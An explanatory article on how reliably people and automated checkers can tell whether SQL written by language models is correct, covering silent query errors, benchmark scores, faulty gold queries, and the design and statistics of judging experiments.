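# How well people judge the correctness of SQL written by language models

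## What a generated SQL query is and how it can be wrong unnoticed

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that most business databases accept. Language models now do this both for people who write SQL every day and for people who have never written any. For example, a sales manager types a question, the model writes a query, and the database runs it and returns a number. Someone, perhaps the manager, an analyst or a developer reviewing code, must then decide whether the query answered the question. That person judges the SQL the model proposed, called the candidate query, usually along with the result it returned.

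### Two queries for one question

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with a row for each item and a column for each property. The schema describes the tables, their columns and the links between them. For example, a shop has three customers. Ana placed two orders in March, Ben placed one and Cleo placed none. A `customers` table holds each customer's id and name, and an `orders` table holds each order's id, date and customer id. The manager asks, "How many customers ordered in March?"

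One way to answer is to join the tables, which means pairing each customer with every order that carries that customer's id. A filter, which SQL writes as `WHERE`, then keeps only the March rows:

| name | order id | order date |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 101 | 4 March |
| Ana | 102 | 19 March |
| Ben | 103 | 11 March |

An aggregate function such as `COUNT`, `SUM` or `AVG` reduces these rows to a single value. Grouping, written `GROUP BY`, does the same separately for each customer, region or month. The manager wants one number, so a model might write:

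```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

This query returns 3 because the joined table has three rows. The right answer is 2, which you get by replacing `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)` to count each customer once. *KwaiSQL* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to choose between candidate queries, uses counting rows versus counting distinct entities as its example of how two queries that both run can differ.

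Without Ana's second order, the joined table has only two rows, and both queries return 2. Someone who looked only at the result in a month when nobody ordered twice could not tell the wrong query from the right one, and the wrong one would overcount as soon as a customer placed a second order. A correct result on one set of data therefore does not prove that a query is correct.

*Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines on training a model to write SQL, has a less obvious example of a wrong query that returns the right answer. The task is to find the average amount one customer spends per book order. The correct query adds up the item prices in each order and then averages the totals, while the wrong query averages the prices of individual items. Both return the same result because every order in that database contains a single item.

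Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, measured how often a query that returns the expected result is still not equivalent to the correct query. Their training procedure rewarded a model whenever its query returned the same result as the gold query, the reference that a benchmark treats as correct. They then used a program to search for databases on which a rewarded query and its gold query return different results. On average, 32.8% of the rewards had gone to queries that were not equivalent to the gold query. This figure does not carry over directly to a finished product, because the model was still in training and some of the differences may concern data that a real database would never hold.

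### Errors that show and errors that do not

Some failures are visible because the database returns an error, the query times out, or the result is an empty table. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,602 wrong queries by hand in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* and found many failures of this sort, such as a call to a nonexistent function `DIVIDE(a, b)` or a reference to a column that belongs to another table. One query searched for `legal` in a column that spells it `Legal`, so it matched nothing.

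An empty result may mean the query is wrong, but it can also be the correct answer. If the query counts rows with `COUNT(*)` and none match, it returns 0 instead of an empty result, so a mistake is harder to notice because 0 looks like any other number.

A query has a silent error when it runs normally but returns a believable wrong answer. Better models seem to make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them are silent. Shen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the same Text-to-SQL system, on the same 1,534 questions. Syntax and schema errors, which include nearly all the errors that stop a query from running, fell from 96 of 786 errors (12%) with GPT-3.5 to 17 of 448 (4%) with GPT-4o. Both models are long out of date, so the totals are too, but the trend matters for anyone who relies on error messages to catch wrong queries.

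Only a few silent errors are common. The examples below show them using the shop's tables, plus some extra columns and a `products` table.

| Silent error | A line of SQL that commits it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated rows after a join | `SELECT SUM(c.credit) FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id` | Ana's credit enters the total twice, once for each order |
| Tie lost to `LIMIT 1` | `SELECT name FROM products ORDER BY sales DESC LIMIT 1` | Two products share first place and only one appears |
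| NULL (a missing value) in a filter | `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city <> 'Paris'` | Customers with no recorded city disappear, because a comparison with NULL is neither true nor false |
| NULL in a sort | `SELECT name FROM products ORDER BY price LIMIT 1` | In some databases a product with no price comes out as the cheapest |
| Inner join instead of left join | `SELECT c.name, COUNT(o.id) FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id GROUP BY c.name` | Cleo is missing from the list; a `LEFT JOIN` would show her with 0 orders |
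| Text match too wide | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE name LIKE 'Ana%'` | Anabel and Anastasia count as Ana |
| Integer division | `SELECT COUNT(*) / COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders` | Three orders by two customers average 1 instead of 1.5 in databases that drop the remainder |

Several of these errors appear in recent generated queries. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) describes candidate queries in which `LIMIT 1` drops tied rows and integer division truncates an average. It also shows that fixing one error can cause another. In one query by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a left join correctly kept the unmatched rows, and the averages correctly skipped their NULLs. A later grouping step then turned each NULL into an extra row of the result, although the join and the grouping each looked right when read alone.

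Researchers disagree about whether a query is wrong if it returns only one of several entries tied for the top value. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error, while Shen and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity in the question, which may not specify how to handle ties. BIRD is a public benchmark of 12,751 questions with gold queries over 95 databases. Its maintainers have accepted both queries that return one tied entry and queries that return all of them since July 2023, according to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Someone who asks for "the best-selling product" may want one name for a headline or every name for a bonus payment, and a reader can't tell which from the SQL alone.

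### How often current models get it wrong

Benchmarks mostly score a generated query by running it and comparing its result with that of the gold query. Wrong queries that happen to return the same result as the gold query raise the scores, and mistakes in the gold queries usually lower them. The scores are still the best available guide to how many wrong queries a person will encounter.

On BIRD, whose databases are fairly small and tidy, the top systems answer about four in five questions correctly. In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 led with 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Later in the year Thinking Machines reported a top leaderboard score of 82%, and scores in the mid-80s for the general models GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Its specialised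 model, ReViSQL-K2.6, scored 91.37% on a version of BIRD with corrected gold queries, and 92.97% when it chose each answer by voting among 16 attempts. The higher score is about the same as BIRD's human baseline of 92.96%, which was set by data engineers and database students on a different, uncorrected set of questions.

An average score can hide large differences between easy and hard questions. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports that its small specialised model correctly answered 77.24% of the questions rated simple in BIRD's hidden test, 64.86% of those rated moderate and 43.51% of those rated challenging. Nearly a quarter of its answers to simple questions were wrong.

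Company databases are larger and worse documented, so researchers have built separate benchmarks to imitate them. One of these, Spider 2.0, uses databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. On XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard for 547 tasks hosted on the Snowflake platform, the leading entry, an agent called Native mini, scores 90.31%, while a generic agent running Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.78%. The leaderboard is undated, but the newest model it names is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The gold answers have been public since December 2024, so developers could have tuned their systems to these tasks, and the top score probably overstates how well the same system would do on a database it had never seen. In a November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna with DIN-SQL, a prompting method from 2023, got 16 of 35 Spider 2.0 tasks right. With so few tasks, the true rate could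 plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 62%.

The lowest scores come from *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark drawn from three private data warehouses. Its databases average 101.5 tables, against 6.8 in BIRD, and its queries average 5.7 joins, against 0.9. In the paper's 2026 revision, an agent called ReFoRCE got the best result, 11.4% correct with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and got 10.8% with GPT-5.2. Accuracy rose only to 30.1% even with hints for every part of the job: the correct tables, columns and links, the company's own terms, and a breakdown of the question into smaller queries. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna did somewhat better, answering 46 of 270 questions (17%) correctly. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from nine categories of difficulty within one part of BEAVER, so the results are not strictly comparable.

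One of BEAVER's questions, about the rooms in "the Stata building", shows why such databases are hard to query. The rooms table identifies buildings only by key, and the correct filter is `FCLT_BUILDING_KEY = 32`. To link rooms to courses, the query must match `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` with `MEET_PLACE`, although the schema declares no link between these columns. A reader who knows SQL well but has never worked with this database cannot tell whether 32 is right.

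Written documentation helps, but scores remain low even with it. *EntSQL* (June 2026) is an enterprise benchmark that supplies long business documents with each question. The best system, Claude Code, averaged 15.9% with the documents, up from 6.8% without them.

Real company questions are not always this hard. ClickHouse, a database company, took 201 questions that its staff had put to an internal analytics agent and ran them against a reconstruction of its own data warehouse. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 76.6% correctly. ClickHouse was testing on its own data, and the questions are whatever its staff happened to ask, but people did need the answers. Most of BEAVER's 9,128 queries recombine pieces of real ones, and experts then checked them. The share of wrong answers ranges from about a quarter on ClickHouse's questions to more than four fifths on BEAVER, and a person checking queries at another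 company has little way of knowing where in that range their own database falls.

### Why there is usually nothing to check against

Benchmarks check a generated query against a gold query, which is supposed to be correct. The sales manager has no gold query, and would not have needed the model if one existed. Zhang and colleagues use the term reference-free validation for the task of deciding whether a candidate query answers the question, given the question, the schema and the query.

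By their definition, a correct query returns the intended answer on every database that the schema and its rules allow, not just the current one. The query that counted rows fails this test because the shop's schema allows a customer to order twice. If the database limited each customer to one order, the same query would be correct. Anyone judging the query therefore needs to know the database's rules as well as the SQL.

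If a trusted reference query exists, software can often prove that the generated query is equivalent to it or find data on which the two differ. Without a reference, the obvious check is to run the generated query, but this can miss errors because the current data may not include ties, missing values or repeat customers. People sometimes build small databases to include such cases. In many companies the data is also private, and the person or program checking the query may not have access to it.

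The question itself can also be ambiguous. *LLMs and SQL*, a course page from Stanford's CS145, presents two readings of a request for "users who don't listen to Taylor Swift" and writes a query for each. The first query removes every row in which a user played a Taylor Swift song and lists the users who remain. It returns all four users, including Mickey, who played two of her songs but also has a row for a Beatles song. The second query excludes everyone who ever played Taylor Swift, which leaves only Pluto, who has played nothing. Most people who asked would surely mean the second reading, but both queries run and both lists look plausible, so only the person who asked can confirm what they meant.

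Software can do part of the checking. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, point out that Text-to-SQL systems generally return their best candidate even when every candidate is wrong. They built automatic checkers that work without a gold query. The checkers flagged 64% of a strong generator's errors, and the other 36% would reach the user as ordinary answers.

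## How to set up and score a judging experiment

In a judging experiment, people see a set of candidate queries, some correct and some wrong, and the experimenter records which ones they accept. The detection rate depends heavily on how the experiment is set up. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, asked 97 students with no programming background to judge the same 30 answers from a small language model. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 volunteers who knew SQL to judge two long queries each. The results are hard to compare because the experiments also differed in almost every other way.

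### Choosing the queries

An experimenter can take a correct query and plant an error in it, for instance by deleting a `DISTINCT`, or can collect mistakes that a model really made. Planting gives control: the experimenter knows where each error is and can show every kind equally often. But the mix of errors is then the experimenter's invention, and the detection rate may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. Crude errors push the rate up. Alrashed and colleagues needed wrong queries to test their automatic checkers and decided against random ones, which are too easy to reject. They used the mistakes of a strong generator, which tend to be near misses. (Some researchers also propose planting wrong queries in an interface that people use for real work.)

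Rai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used errors made by models. Such errors go out of date as models improve. Rai and colleagues chose a fine-tuned T5-base partly because a mediocre model produces plenty of both right and wrong answers. It got 57.9% of the questions right on Spider, an older and easier benchmark than BIRD, and its mistakes may be easier to spot than those of a 2026 model.

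The base rate is the share of candidates that are correct. In the study by Rai and colleagues, 17 of 30 candidates were correct. Zhang and colleagues prepared two correct and two wrong candidates for each of two questions, then dropped one correct candidate per question because too few people had judged it. That left 12 verdicts on correct queries and 22 on wrong ones, so the study provides little evidence about false rejections.

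Real base rates vary far more than this. Alrashed and colleagues found that one strong generator got 83% of queries right on Spider and 59% on BIRD. Zhang and colleagues tested language models as judges on 305 queries from harder benchmarks, of which only 62 (20%) were correct. The base rate probably also changes how people judge. Someone who expects nine queries in ten to be correct has good reason to want more evidence before rejecting one, so a detection rate measured on an even mix of correct and incorrect queries may overstate the share of errors people would catch in a workplace where most queries are correct.

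### What the judge sees, learns and may use

Rai and colleagues showed participants the question, a few sample rows from each table, the answer and an explanation of it, but hid the SQL. This design tests whether people notice that an answer looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues showed the question, the schema and the SQL, but no answer, which tests whether people can find a fault in the code.

Showing judges the query results can make their verdicts less accurate. *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) had the language model GPT-4o judge generated queries with the gold query beside them. When both queries returned the same result, showing it lowered the model's agreement with human experts from 88% to 82%, apparently because the match made it more likely to accept the generated query. When the results differed, showing them raised agreement from 94% to 99%. People may react differently, but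 a believable result could easily reassure them too.

After each verdict, Rai and colleagues also told participants whether they had been right, in both the 10 practice tasks and the 30 scored ones. Feedback can teach people which clues to trust and how often the model is right. At work, someone who accepts a silent error may find out months later or never, so participants who get feedback are better informed than most people who judge SQL at work.

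The students received course credit, and the SQL readers received a small gift card. If careless verdicts have no consequences, participants will probably catch fewer errors than an analyst who has to defend the query's result in a meeting. A bonus for each right verdict would help, but when 80% of the queries are correct, a participant can collect 80% of the bonuses by accepting every query. A larger bonus for catching a wrong query would remove much of the incentive to do that.

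Time limits are risky because judging times vary so much between tasks. Kim and colleagues' volunteers took about two hours to grade 200 queries, or 36 seconds each, with a gold query to compare against. Zhang and colleagues' participants had no gold query and took a median of almost nine minutes to judge a whole query. A limit that suits the first task would force participants to guess in the second. Experimenters can instead record the time, as Zhang and colleagues did, to see who hurried.

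Zhang and colleagues supervised their participants in person or over video, and no participant consulted a language model. Their results measure what people can do alone, although many people at work would paste the query into a chatbot. If the experimenter allows that, the result depends on the chatbot. Alrashed and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether queries were correct, and it accepted 77.5% of the wrong ones. A participant who trusted it would miss most errors, however well they read SQL. Running the experiment both with and without a chatbot would separate its effect from the participants' own ability.

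### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct queries and rejects 40% of wrong ones. The table shows this judge's scores on two sets of 100 queries, one with 80 correct queries and the other with 20.

| Measure | Calculation | 80 correct | 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong queries rejected ÷ all wrong queries | 8/20 = 40% | 32/80 = 40% |
| False-acceptance rate | Wrong queries accepted ÷ all wrong queries | 12/20 = 60% | 48/80 = 60% |
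| False-rejection rate | Correct queries rejected ÷ all correct queries | 4/80 = 5% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Total accuracy | Right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 84% | 51% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the detection rate and the share of correct queries accepted | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Errors among accepted queries | Wrong queries accepted ÷ all queries accepted | 12/88 = 14% | 48/67 = 72% |

Total accuracy is the easiest measure to misread. In the first set the judge scores 84%, only 4 points more than it would by accepting every query. If 90 of the 100 queries were correct, the judge would score 89.5%, slightly less than the 90% it would get by accepting everything, even though it would still catch 4 of the 10 wrong queries. In the second set the judge scores 51%, while rejecting everything would score 80%.

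Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is 50% for anyone who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin, whatever the base rate. But it weights both kinds of mistake equally, though they are seldom equally bad. A false rejection may take ten minutes to recheck, while a false acceptance may put a wrong revenue figure in an annual report. The detection rate and the false-rejection rate should therefore always appear side by side.

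A detection rate means little on its own, because a checker that rejects every query catches every error. Alrashed and colleagues' checkers reached their 64% detection rate only when a query had to pass all three checks, and they also rejected 33% of the queries labelled correct. When a query had to pass only one check, the detection rate fell to 9% and false rejections fell to 1%.

The last row of the table matters most to people who use the queries. Of the queries the judge accepts, 14% are wrong at one company and 72% at the other, even though the judge is equally skilled at both. Both cases are realistic, since their base rates are close to those on Spider and in Zhang and colleagues' test of language models.

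That test also shows how precision can make a judge look better than it is when few of the queries are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 61 of the 243 wrong queries and 6 of the 62 correct ones. Its precision was therefore 91%, meaning that 91% of the queries it rejected were wrong. But rejecting queries at random would have given a precision of about 80%, because 80% of all the queries were wrong. The model's detection rate was only 25%.

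### Deciding which queries are correct

All of these measures require the experimenter to know which queries are correct. The easiest way to decide is to compare each query's results with the gold query's on one database, as the benchmarks do. But two different queries can return the same result. Alrashed and colleagues describe a BIRD question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, where the gold query counts rows and the generated query counts distinct cities, yet both give the same number. For Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 cities, the gold query would be wrong.

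Kim and colleagues measured how often comparing a query's result with the gold query's result gives the wrong verdict. They took 200 generated queries for BIRD questions, 100 that returned the same result as the gold query and 100 that did not. Three SQL experts, each with more than three years' experience, graded all 200 and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 21 of the matching queries wrong and 17 of the non-matching queries correct. A correct query can fail to match if, for example, it puts the columns in a different order or returns tied entries that the gold query drops.

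These errors would distort a judging experiment. A participant who agreed with the experts on every query, but was scored against matching results, would appear to have a detection rate of 83% and a false-rejection rate of 21%.

A stricter test is to search for a database on which the two queries return different results, as Zhu and Choi did with their training rewards. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) translates both queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to look for a small database that satisfies them and makes the results differ. The search starts with at most one row per table and goes up to five. *SPOTIT* then runs both queries on any database the solver finds to confirm the difference. With this test, the measured accuracy of ten Text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's development set, the part of the benchmark with public answers, fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points.

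If the solver finds no database on which the queries differ, they could still differ on a larger one. No program can decide equivalence for all SQL queries, and *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) warns that a finite search gives no unlimited guarantee, even when a solver runs it. The solver may also be unable to handle some queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues' tool could handle at least 93% of the relevant query pairs from each system on BIRD, but only 51% to 61% on Spider 2.0. A later version, SpotIt+, lets users add rules about what the data can contain, which helps exclude differences that depend on unrealistic data.

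The larger problem is that an equivalence check only compares a query with the gold query, which may be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 differences between generated and gold queries by hand. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%; in most of the others, the gold query was wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the ordinary test, but the search found data on which each of their queries gave a different result from the gold query. The gold query was wrong on 31 of these questions, and the systems were wrong on only 2.

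That leaves expert grading, but experts disagree. In *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students independently judged whether each of 298 BIRD gold queries answered its question, which is much the same task that participants face in a judging experiment. They agreed on 86% of the queries, and two professors decided the rest. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers also report kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for the two students and 0.79 for Kim and colleagues' three experts before discussion. With this much disagreement among careful graders, some judgments scored as mistakes in a judging experiment will be differences of opinion.

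### How many gold queries are wrong

The best-known recent audit is *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026). An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 first examined each example and ran its own queries to test the gold query. Human experts then checked everything the agent flagged and looked for similar errors elsewhere in the same databases. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public gold queries.

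The 53% and 63% figures include ambiguous questions and mistaken notes about the subject, as well as wrong SQL. For example, one BIRD note defines "grades 1 through 12" as K-12, which also includes kindergarten. The most common problem, found in 58% of the faulty examples from each benchmark, was that the annotator had misunderstood the data or the schema. Another kind of error is SQL that does not match the question, as in a Spider 2.0 query that swaps latitude and longitude.

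In a separate random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set, 41 gold queries needed correcting. For six of the questions, Jin and Zhu also had to add rows to the database, because wrong queries were returning the right answer by luck. One question asks for the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, but the database stores lap times as text, which sorts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. No lap in the data was long enough for this to change the answer, so they added one of just over 11 minutes.

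Other audits give lower rates. Zhou and colleagues found 68 faulty examples in a random sample of 200 from BIRD's development set. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day human review that corrected 412 examples in the same set. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) covers 106 BIRD questions about finance, including one that asks for the oldest person but has a gold query that returns the youngest.

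| Audit | Examples checked | Share faulty | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | 63% | Query, question or note |
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD Mini-Dev | 53% | Query, question or note |
| Jin and Zhu | 100 random, BIRD development set | 41% | Query |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 random, BIRD development set | 34% | Mostly the query; also ambiguous questions, inconsistent data and bad notes |
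| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534, BIRD development set | 27% | Query, question or note |
| *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* | 106 on finance, BIRD development set | 22–25% | Query |

Much of the spread comes from what the auditors counted, and some from how hard they looked. Zhu and Choi describe two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. One corrects only the gold queries and changes 16.1% of them. The other also corrects the questions and notes, and it changes 26.5% of the gold queries. The rates in the two random samples, 34% and 41%, are within sampling error of each other, so about a third of the development set is probably faulty in some way.

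BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faulty examples that Zhou and colleagues had found were unchanged, so an experimenter who uses it still needs to check each gold query by hand.

Faulty gold queries can make a judge look worse than it is. Alrashed and colleagues' best single checker, which tests a query on made-up data, seemed to reject 16.9% of correct queries. When they examined 90 of the rejected gold queries, they found that 63 were wrong. After allowing for this, they estimated the false-rejection rate at 8.6%.

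The same problem may affect Rai and colleagues' experiment, which took its 30 questions from Spider's development set. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 27% of that set is faulty. At that rate, about eight of the 30 questions would have a faulty reference. Not every fault would change a verdict, but those that did would have caused the feedback to mark students' correct judgments as wrong.

### Repeated verdicts and small samples

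Rai and colleagues collected 2,910 verdicts, 30 from each of 97 people, but these verdicts are not independent. A trusting person accepts most of what they see, so you can partly predict some of their verdicts from the others. Verdicts on the same query also resemble each other, because most people miss a well-hidden error.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost when verdicts are correlated. If each person gives *m* verdicts and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 30 verdicts each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so 2,910 verdicts give about as much information as 750 independent ones. The same correlation among the 97 verdicts on each query would give a factor of 10.6, equivalent to about 275 independent verdicts. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but ignoring the correlation understates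 the uncertainty and can make chance differences look real.

Adding more students does not solve the second problem. Only 13 of the 30 answers were wrong, so each wrong answer would still account for almost 8 percentage points of the detection rate. A different 13 could have given a noticeably different rate. Comparisons between groups of students are safer, because every group judged the same 30 answers.

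Zhang and colleagues had each participant judge one query whole and another split into parts, so nobody was counted twice under either method, but the samples are small. With whole queries, participants caught the error in 4 of the 11 verdicts on wrong queries (36%, exact 95% confidence interval 11% to 69%). They accepted the correct query in all 6 of the other verdicts, but the 95% interval for the false-rejection rate still extends to 46%. These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the verdicts were independent, when the 11 verdicts on wrong queries cover only four queries, written for two questions.

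Larger experiments take a lot of judging time. Measuring a detection rate of around 40% to within 10 points either way takes about 92 independent verdicts on wrong queries. If 80% of the candidates are correct, as they might be at work, that means 460 verdicts, or roughly 70 hours of judging at nine minutes each. Showing participants a larger share of wrong queries reduces the hours needed, but that share may differ from what they see at work. For the same number of hours, an experimenter usually learns more by having a few people judge each of many queries than by having everyone judge the same few. The analysis should then allow for differences between people and between queries, for example with a statistical model that includes both.

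## Non-programmers who judge from the result

According to *SQLucid* (2024), people who cannot read SQL and have no extra help can only judge whether the result looks reasonable. In an experiment by Rai and colleagues that tested how well this works, 97 students caught slightly less than half of the wrong answers and rejected three in ten of the correct ones.

### What the students saw

The study recruited the students through a university psychology department and ran online. Another 18 people started but did not finish, possibly because they could not follow the task, so the results may slightly overstate how well non-programmers in general perform.

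In each task, students saw a question, such as "Return the name of the airport with code 'AKO'", and the answer that the model's query had fetched from the full database, but not the query itself. They could notice if the answer was a number when the question asked for a name, or a list when it asked for one item. But the few sample rows they could open were rarely enough to work out the right answer, and they had no reason to know anything about the airports, schools or singers in these databases.

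Rai and colleagues assigned each student at random to one of three kinds of explanation:

- One group saw only a confidence score, a percentage meant to show how sure the model was of its query.
- The next group saw the score and the question with its most influential words highlighted. For the airport question these were "name", "airport", "code" and "AKO".
- The last group saw both of these and a description of the query in plain English steps: take all the airports, keep those whose code is AKO, return the name. Each step had its own score, and most had their own highlights.

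| | All students | Score only | Score and highlights | Score, highlights and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97 | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| Correct answers accepted | 70.2% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 72.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (detection rate) | 47.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Total accuracy | 60.4% | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| Average time per answer | 24 seconds | 17 seconds | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |

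### How much their verdicts were worth

A total accuracy of 60.4% means about 18 right verdicts out of 30. Accepting everything would have given 17, or 56.7%.

The students learned something from what they saw. They rejected 48% of the wrong answers, whereas rejecting answers at random at their overall rate of about 38% would have caught only 38% of the wrong ones. But this is a small gain for someone who has to use the accepted answers. The average student accepted 11.9 of the 17 correct answers and 6.8 of the 13 wrong ones, so about 36% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 43% of all the answers. (The 36% is derived from the published rates; Rai and colleagues do not report it.) By the same arithmetic, 45% of the answers that students rejected were correct.

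The students may have done poorly partly because results contain few clues. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested how well various signals separate right queries from wrong ones, using GPT-4o-mini's answers to 800 BIRD questions. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random correct query scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Checking whether the query ran and returned any rows also gave 50%, because wrong queries usually return rows too.

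Even an empty result is a more reliable sign of error on some databases than on others. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, had GPT-5.1 answer questions from two benchmarks. On BIRD, answers that rested on an empty result were right only 3% to 7% of the time. On Spider, the benchmark that the students' questions came from, they were right 73% of the time, possibly because some Spider questions have no matching rows in its small databases. A person who learned to distrust empty results on BIRD would often reject correct answers on Spider.

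Knowing the subject can matter more than anything visible in the answer. Venkat and Anjali give an invented example, based on cases they have met, in which someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2. The correct count is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's identifier. A safety officer who knows that the state has hundreds of sites would probably reject the 2 at once, while a student would have no reason to doubt it.

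Someone without that knowledge could still check a result by asking more questions. Rai and colleagues suggest checking "List the names of professors in the CS department above age 56" by also asking for the name and age of every professor in the department. The user can then see whether the first list left out anyone over 56. This check requires no knowledge of SQL, but Rai and colleagues did not test it, and the second answer could repeat the first one's mistake.

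### Whether more explanation helped

The group shown plain English steps spent twice as long on each answer as the other groups but was no more accurate overall. Compared with the score-only group, it accepted about 4 percentage points more of the correct answers and of the wrong answers. The steps seem to have made students more willing to accept answers, but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

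Even the 4.2-point gap in detection rates could be due to chance. Its 95% interval would run from about 2.5 points in favour of the steps to 11 points against them if all the verdicts were independent. The verdicts were not independent, so the true interval is wider.

Rai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the middle level, the score with highlighted words, works best. The overall results don't support this, since that group had the lowest accuracy of the three, though by only a point. The researchers base their conclusion mainly on how the groups changed during the session. Over the 30 answers, the middle group's accuracy and time per answer both rose, while both fell in the other two groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the middle group stayed engaged and learned to use the explanation, while the others grew tired or confused.

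The trends are too uncertain to support that conclusion. Rai and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy at each position in the session, but they reported neither the slopes nor any test of them. Each point on the chart averages only 30 to 35 verdicts, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. A line fitted to 30 such points could rise or fall by about 10 percentage points over the session by chance. The middle group's average was also no higher than the others', so it could have finished ahead only if it started behind. A longer session might show a real advantage.

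The other argument for the middle level is that trust fell least in that group. The students filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the session, and trust fell in every group. A smaller fall is not clearly better. The model was wrong on 13 of 30 answers and the students had accepted more than half of the wrong ones, so a large loss of trust would have been reasonable.

Students who spent longer on an answer were more often right, except in the score-only group. Rai and colleagues infer that explanations work if people take the time to read them. That may be true, but careful students may both read for longer and judge better, whatever the explanation. An experimenter would have to vary the reading time to test the inference.

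Practice did not help much either. Overall accuracy drifted down over the 40 rounds, despite feedback after every verdict. The same doubts apply to this trend as to the others, but there is no sign of steady improvement.

### Why the confidence score could not help

All three groups saw the confidence score, but it was nearly useless because almost all the scores were above 95%, while only 57% of the answers were correct. Several students complained about this, including one who found it interesting that the system was "99.99% certain, but was actually incorrect".

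The confidence scores were so high because Rai and colleagues took a plain average of the probabilities that the model gave to each token, the small pieces in which it writes a query. Most tokens in a query are nearly certain, because the earlier ones largely determine them. After `GROUP`, for instance, the next word has to be `BY`. The average therefore stays high even if the model gave a low probability to the part that determines whether the query is correct.

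Suppose a model writes a 30-token query and assigns a probability of 99.9% to each of 29 tokens. At the remaining token, it chooses between counting rows and counting distinct customers, and gives its choice a probability of only 40%. The average of the 30 probabilities is still 97.9%. Their product is 39%, which is a much better warning.

*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) compared these methods on several models. With GPT-4o-mini on Spider, averaging gave an AUC of 68% and multiplying gave 77%. On BIRD, where queries are longer, multiplying did slightly worse than averaging (72% against 75%), because the product of many probabilities slightly below 1 is low even for a correct query. The best method on both benchmarks, with 80% on Spider and 83% on BIRD, ignored tokens that cannot affect the result, such as extra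 spaces, and treated equivalent spellings as one.

Even a weak score can rank answers in a somewhat informative way. The T5 model's scores were somewhat lower on the hardest questions, and the score-only group did better than the others on the easiest and hardest questions, though only three of the 30 questions were in the hardest category. But students who see 97% on one answer and 99% on the next are unlikely to guess that the difference matters more than the numbers themselves.

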